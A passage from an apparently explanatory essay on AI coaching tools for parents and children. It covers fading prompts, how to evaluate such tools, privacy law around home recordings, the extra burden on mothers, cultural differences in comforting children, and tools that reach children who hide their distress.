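With fading, the coach gradually gives the father more time to act before it helps. At first it might prompt him to crouch as soon as the boy screams. Later it waits five seconds, then ten, and it stops once he has crouched unprompted in four of the last five outbursts. If he stops crouching on his own, the prompts return for a while. The coach should keep giving safety warnings throughout, but it fades the prompts for each skill separately, because a father may learn to crouch long before he learns to name a feeling.

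Counting how often the father behaves well with the coach on can't show whether this has worked. The following figures are invented, and give the number of outbursts out of ten in which a father gets down to the boy's level before speaking:

| | Before the coach | After three months, coach on | After three months, coach off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father who has learned the skill | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| A father who depends on prompts | 2 | 8 | 3 |

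The count that opens each PCIT session is a version of this test. Researchers could do the same with software by randomly assigning families to a coach that prompts less over time, one that keeps prompting, or none. The software would stop prompting in occasional, randomly chosen weeks, so that parents couldn't switch it off only in easy weeks. After three months, the researchers would remove it, and a month later they would compare how parents in each group responded when their child lost a game.

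A company that charges by the month has little reason to run this test. If its coach teaches well, parents need it less and may cancel. Charging once for a fixed-length course would remove some of this conflict of interest.

### Recording a family at home

A coach that listens for distress also picks up everything else, including arguments, phone calls and visitors' conversations. PACEE builds an emotional profile of the child as well. A four-year-old can't meaningfully agree to this, and at fourteen he might object to a record of how badly he used to react to losing.

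In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats an identifiable person's voice as personal data. A parent who films a tantrum for the family album is covered by an exemption for household activities, but a company that processes the recording is not. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent. It must collect only the data it needs and, in many circumstances, delete that data on request. Stricter rules apply if the software infers something about the child's health, such as a possible disorder. Li and colleagues avoided uploading speech with their robot, but the GDPR doesn't forbid all such uploads.

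American law has more gaps. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. But the law covers only services that are aimed at children or know they are collecting a child's data. It clearly applies to a talking toy, but it is less clear how far it covers a coach whose only user is the parent while the child screams in the background. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds therapists and insurers but generally not an app that a parent downloads independently. Some states also require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, which could include a visiting relative.

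Parental consent to recording isn't enough when the parent's interests and the child's differ. A parent might use recordings in a custody dispute, or an abusive partner might search them. The best safeguard is to record less. The coach could listen only after the parent presses a button, process speech on the phone and delete it within minutes. The parent then couldn't check a disputed judgement later, and a smaller model on the phone might give worse advice. For most families, the added privacy seems worth these drawbacks.

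### More work for mothers

In practice, coaching parents often means coaching mothers. Mothers made up 12 of the 16 parents who tested PACEE and 17 of the 21 who tested COMPASS. In the trial analysed by Liao and colleagues, 88 per cent of the caregivers were mothers. If a coach always alerts the mother, it could make her responsible for every tantrum, even when the father is also at home.

An AI coach could also take up the little rest a mother has. Cerniglia and Cimino cite interviews in which mothers described using their phones to relieve boredom or get support while feeding or rocking a baby. Some said these short breaks helped them return to the baby with more patience. A coach that used those minutes for practice might improve a mother's technique but leave her more tired.

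Software could instead share the work by alternating prompts between two adults or sending them to whoever is nearest. Fathers will take part if someone asks them. Five of the eight parents who helped Mei and colleagues design COMPASS were fathers, and men attended at least one session in 40 per cent of families in the Mexican American trial. But a single mother has nobody to alternate with, and better prompts can't replace childcare or a shorter working day.

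### Families who handle feelings differently

In emotion coaching, a parent names a child's anger and talks about it with the child. Not every family thinks a child should voice anger at an adult, or that talking is the best comfort. Software that scored caregivers on Gottman's five steps might give no credit to a grandmother who silently sits beside a crying boy and peels him an orange, even if this comforts him.

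Parents who used PACEE wanted to set some of the limits themselves. One told Mei and colleagues that the AI shouldn't press on subjects that parents find taboo and children find sensitive. Another said that setting goals for a child was up to the parents. All the families who tested PACEE and COMPASS were Chinese, so these preferences and the usefulness of the advice may differ elsewhere.

The core of live coaching can probably work across cultures. In the Mexican American trial, 21 families received a version of PCIT adapted to their culture, 19 received the standard version and 18 received the usual treatment. Families who received PCIT did better than those given the usual treatment, but the groups were too small to show whether the adapted version worked better than the standard one. Therapists can also adjust as they go, for example by trying a different phrase when they notice a father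 stiffen.

An app could ask parents beforehand how their family shows comfort, which words they use for feelings and which subjects to avoid. It should respect the family's customs, but it shouldn't help any parent hit, threaten or humiliate a child, even if the parent calls that tradition.

### Distress that parents do not hear

A coach that waits for a scream or a parent's question will miss a child who hides his distress. A four-year-old who loses a game shows that he is upset, but by eight he may go to his room, close the door and say that he is fine. He may also have good reason not to tell his parents, if he is upset about their arguments or afraid of how they will react.

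The case for a child-facing tool is stronger with an older child than with a toddler, because an older child can choose when to use it and can practise a skill alone. But *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence*, the protocol for a trial of Purrble with 134 children aged eight to ten, acknowledged that there was then no quantitative evidence of its effect on children. *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* describes a later randomised trial of Purrble with an older group at risk of self-harm, whose parents may not know what is wrong. Participants could use the toy however they liked.

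Such a tool can still lead the child back to an adult. In *They Don't Come With a Handbook*, a parent and child fill in a bedtime diary about how Purrble felt that day and why, which lets the child raise something painful without saying it happened to him. A conversational tool could ask whether he wants to tell his father, an aunt or a teacher, and help him work out how to start. It shouldn't secretly send his parents a report, because a child who discovers one may stop confiding in anyone. If he says he wants to hurt himself or that someone is hurting him, the tool has to bring in an adult, but not automatically the parent.
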